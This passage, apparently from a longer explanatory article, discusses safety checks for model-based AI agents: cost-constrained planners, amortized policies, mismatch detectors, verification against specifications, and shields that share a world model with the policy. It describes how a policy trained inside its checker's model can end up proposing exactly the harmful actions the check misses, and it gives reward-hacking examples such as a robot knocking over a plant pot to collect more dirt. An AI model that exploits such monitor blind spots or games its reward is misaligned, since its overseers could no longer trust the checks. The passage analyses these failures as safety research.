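Here H is the length of the rollout and L that of the episode. Ignoring discounting, a single collision with a cost of 1 in a 15-step rollout would count as about 67 over a 1,000-step episode. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, the planner ranks those by reward and discards the rest. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first. It then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats the process, much as PlaNet does.

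### Do costs in planning bind a reactive mode?

Planning at every step is too slow for some uses, so Huang and colleagues also trained a policy that acts without planning. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a similar design, an agent with two modes. In the planning mode, the agent looks for actions whose predicted consequences have the lowest cost. In the reactive mode, it follows an amortized policy, which copies the planner's choices without using the model's predictions or the costs.

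The designers of LeCun's agent permanently fix some of its cost functions. These functions constrain every plan, but they can affect the reactive mode only through its training. In the planning version of SafeDreamer, for example, the policy that suggests actions learns from reward alone, and only the planner filters out unsafe actions. If someone switched off the planner to save time, the remaining policy would not have been trained to avoid collisions.

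The version that acts without planning includes the cost in the policy's own training. In simplified form, training maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b)

where b is the cost limit and λ is a weight that rises while the cost is above the limit. On five navigation tasks with camera images, this policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safety-oriented agent based on Dreamer, at 94.3% lower cost. Neither version of SafeDreamer was better everywhere. The planner earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the policy found a precise way to push a box that the planner's short search missed.

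Costs can therefore shape a reactive policy if its training includes them. However, the 94.3% reduction was measured on the tasks the agent trained on, so it does not show that the policy would avoid a new hazard. If an engineer added a cost later, it would affect the planning mode at once but the reactive mode only after further training, as in the locked-door example.

Copying a planner can also introduce harm that the planner avoided. Suppose the planner steers around a vase by turning 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. A network that minimises its squared error on these examples will average the two turns and steer straight into the vase. A network that assigns a probability to each turn avoids this mistake, but any imperfect copy may still take actions that the planner would reject under its costs. The agent could simulate the reactive mode's proposed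 actions and apply the planner's costs to them, but this would bring back some of the computation that the reactive mode was meant to save.

### Planning only when something looks wrong

An agent could save computation by planning only when there are signs that its policy is unreliable. One possible sign is disagreement between the policy and the planner. The agent of Fountas and colleagues measures this at every step, but it has to run the planner to do so. It would save computation only if it relied on earlier measurements or occasional spot checks. Agreement is also weak evidence that an action is safe, because the policy learns from the planner and can copy its mistakes.

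Detecting a mismatch between prediction and observation takes less computation. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang and colleagues use this mismatch to decide how long a robot should follow a plan. Their world action model generates up to 64 actions and a prediction of what the camera will record. As the robot moves, a small network called FFDC compares the latest image with the prediction, taking into account the remaining actions and the instruction. It returns a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot continues if the confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise replans. Each check takes 0.015 seconds.

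The researchers tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot:

| How long the robot follows a plan | Success | Plans per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 actions | 65.83% | 25.44 | 84.4 s |
| Always 64 actions | 61.67% | 6.38 | 38.8 s |
| Up to 64 actions, with FFDC | 75.00% | 6.60 | 41.1 s |

FFDC raised success by 9.17 percentage points over planning every 16 actions, while making 74.06% fewer plans. The comparison with 64-action plans better isolates the benefit of checking, and there success rose by 13.33 points with almost no extra planning. The gain was much smaller in simulation, where success across 50 tasks in randomized scenes rose from 87.40% to 88.20%.

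Removing the predicted images from FFDC's input lowered success on five hard simulated tasks from 76.4% to 71.6%, so the images do contribute to the check. But FFDC's decisions are far from reliable. The researchers matched them with runs of the same tasks in which the robot always followed the full plan. Those runs failed in 77.8% of cases where FFDC's decision was to replan, but also in 31.6% of cases where it was to continue. FFDC's training examples of failure came from a small number of failed runs and from actions the researchers deliberately corrupted, so it may miss other kinds of failure.

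This design detects mismatches between predicted and observed outcomes, so it can miss harm that was predicted. If a robot pours coffee over a laptop exactly as its video predicted, there is no mismatch to make FFDC interrupt. Catching this would require a scoring function or rule that marks the predicted outcome as bad.

### Verifying consequences against a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes checking a system's effects without having to work out its intentions. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system could affect its surroundings. A *verifier* then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

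The world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where feasible, it should also allow for more than could really happen, as a safety margin. Suppose the specification for the vacuum cleaner is that it never falls down the stairs. The model must include wet floors but can leave out the colour of the walls. If the robot can slide at most 3 centimetres, the model might allow for 5. A verifier could then try to prove that no action available to the policy near the stairs would carry the robot over the edge.

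The proof would hold whether the robot was heading for its dock or for some dirt. Similarly, an engineer could prove that neither of the two corridor agents ever leaves the corridor without finding out which one seeks the coin.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the model behind it:

P(violation) ≤ limit proved in the model + P(the model leaves out something that matters)

If the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million per step, the limit over 10,000 steps is 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that the model omits something important, such as a dog that pushes the robot, the overall limit is 3%. No further proof within the model can bring it below 2%.

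*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models designed for this kind of verification. It cites existing methods that measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses. Such a measurement could replace part of the guess in the second term, but only for conditions similar to those it was made under.

The specification can also leave something out. For example, a proof about the stairs doesn't show that the cat's tail is safe. The agent's intentions matter here too, because an agent with an unwanted aim may cause harm in a way that nobody thought to rule out.

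### When the policy and the check share a model

Even a very accurate check lets some harm through. Suppose a policy makes a million proposals, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the check misses 1% of the harmful ones, ten harmful actions still pass. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless proposals, it blocks 9,990 harmless actions and 990 harmful ones. Only about 9% of the blocked actions would have done harm, so an engineer who reviewed the alarms might soon stop taking them seriously.

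This calculation assumes that the policy's harmful proposals are a representative sample of all harmful actions. That assumption fails if the policy was trained inside the same model that checks it. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful actions and the model recognises 990 of them. Training in the model penalises those 990 but not the other 10. If training worked perfectly, the policy would stop proposing the 990 but might still propose the 10. The check would then miss every harmful action the policy proposed, even though a test on randomly chosen harmful actions would show a miss rate of 1%.

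Less thorough training has a milder effect. If it removed 95% of the actions that the model correctly predicts to be harmful, about 50 would remain alongside the 10 whose harm it fails to predict, and the check would miss 17% of the total. In both cases training reduces the number of harmful proposals, but the check adds less protection than its measured accuracy suggests. The outcome is worse if the model also overestimates the reward for those 10 actions, because training then makes the policy more likely to choose them.

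Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, that a world model is useful as an evaluator only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. The shield of He and colleagues shares its world model with the policy, as does the DreamerV3-based shield in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss one in 10,000. If the second model had learned from the same data and missed half of what the first one missed, 50 in 10,000 would still pass. To estimate the miss rate, an engineer should test the check on actions that the trained policy proposes and get the outcomes from a source other than the shared model, such as a trusted simulator.

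### Millidge's case for amortized policies

A planner's decisions are easier to inspect, but Millidge argues that amortized policies may be safer in another respect. A planner with enough computing time can find actions unlike any it has taken before, while an amortized policy will probably stay close to its past behaviour, even in a new situation. If harmful actions are very unlikely in its training data, better training should make the policy match that pattern more closely. The main danger is then that the network generalizes wrongly. Designers can also influence such a policy through both its data and its reward.

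Suppose the robot vacuum earns a reward for every bit of dirt it picks up. A planner might find that knocking over a plant pot gives it more dirt to pick up, even if the robot has never touched one. A policy trained on recordings of ordinary cleaning would be unlikely to try this.

Critics reply that the protection depends on where the training data come from. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces much of its own data while searching for reward. With enough training, a policy that learns from imagined rollouts could discover the plant pot too, and screening all that experience might be as hard as screening a planner's search. Another objection is that almost any behaviour can be described as following a distribution learned from data, so fitting that description does not make a system harmless.

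Millidge also expects designers to be able to predict, at least in theory, how an amortized policy will behave outside its training data, partly because the performance of neural networks improves in a regular way with more data and computation. But those regularities mostly concern situations like the ones in training, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar ones. Staying close to past behaviour can also be unsafe, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

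A policy network may also do some planning of its own. Millidge accepts this but considers powerful search unlikely in networks that make a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The Sokoban agent makes repeated passes, and Leela's single-pass network looks ahead only in some positions, so neither is strong evidence against Millidge's view.

In practice, planners may also be less free to depart from the learned policy than the argument implies. The MuZero agents gained little from plans far from their policy prior, partly because their models and value networks were unreliable for such plans. A better model would remove some of that restriction, making the planner more capable but also more likely to find an unexpected harmful plan.

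Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for a policy that imitates carefully screened examples, and weaker for one that learns by reinforcement inside a world model. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine amortized policies with planning. If a planner may choose only among actions to which the imitating policy assigns a high probability, its behaviour stays closer to the examples, and an engineer can still read how the planner compared those actions. The planner could still choose a harmful action if the policy gave it a high probability and the world model failed to predict the harm.
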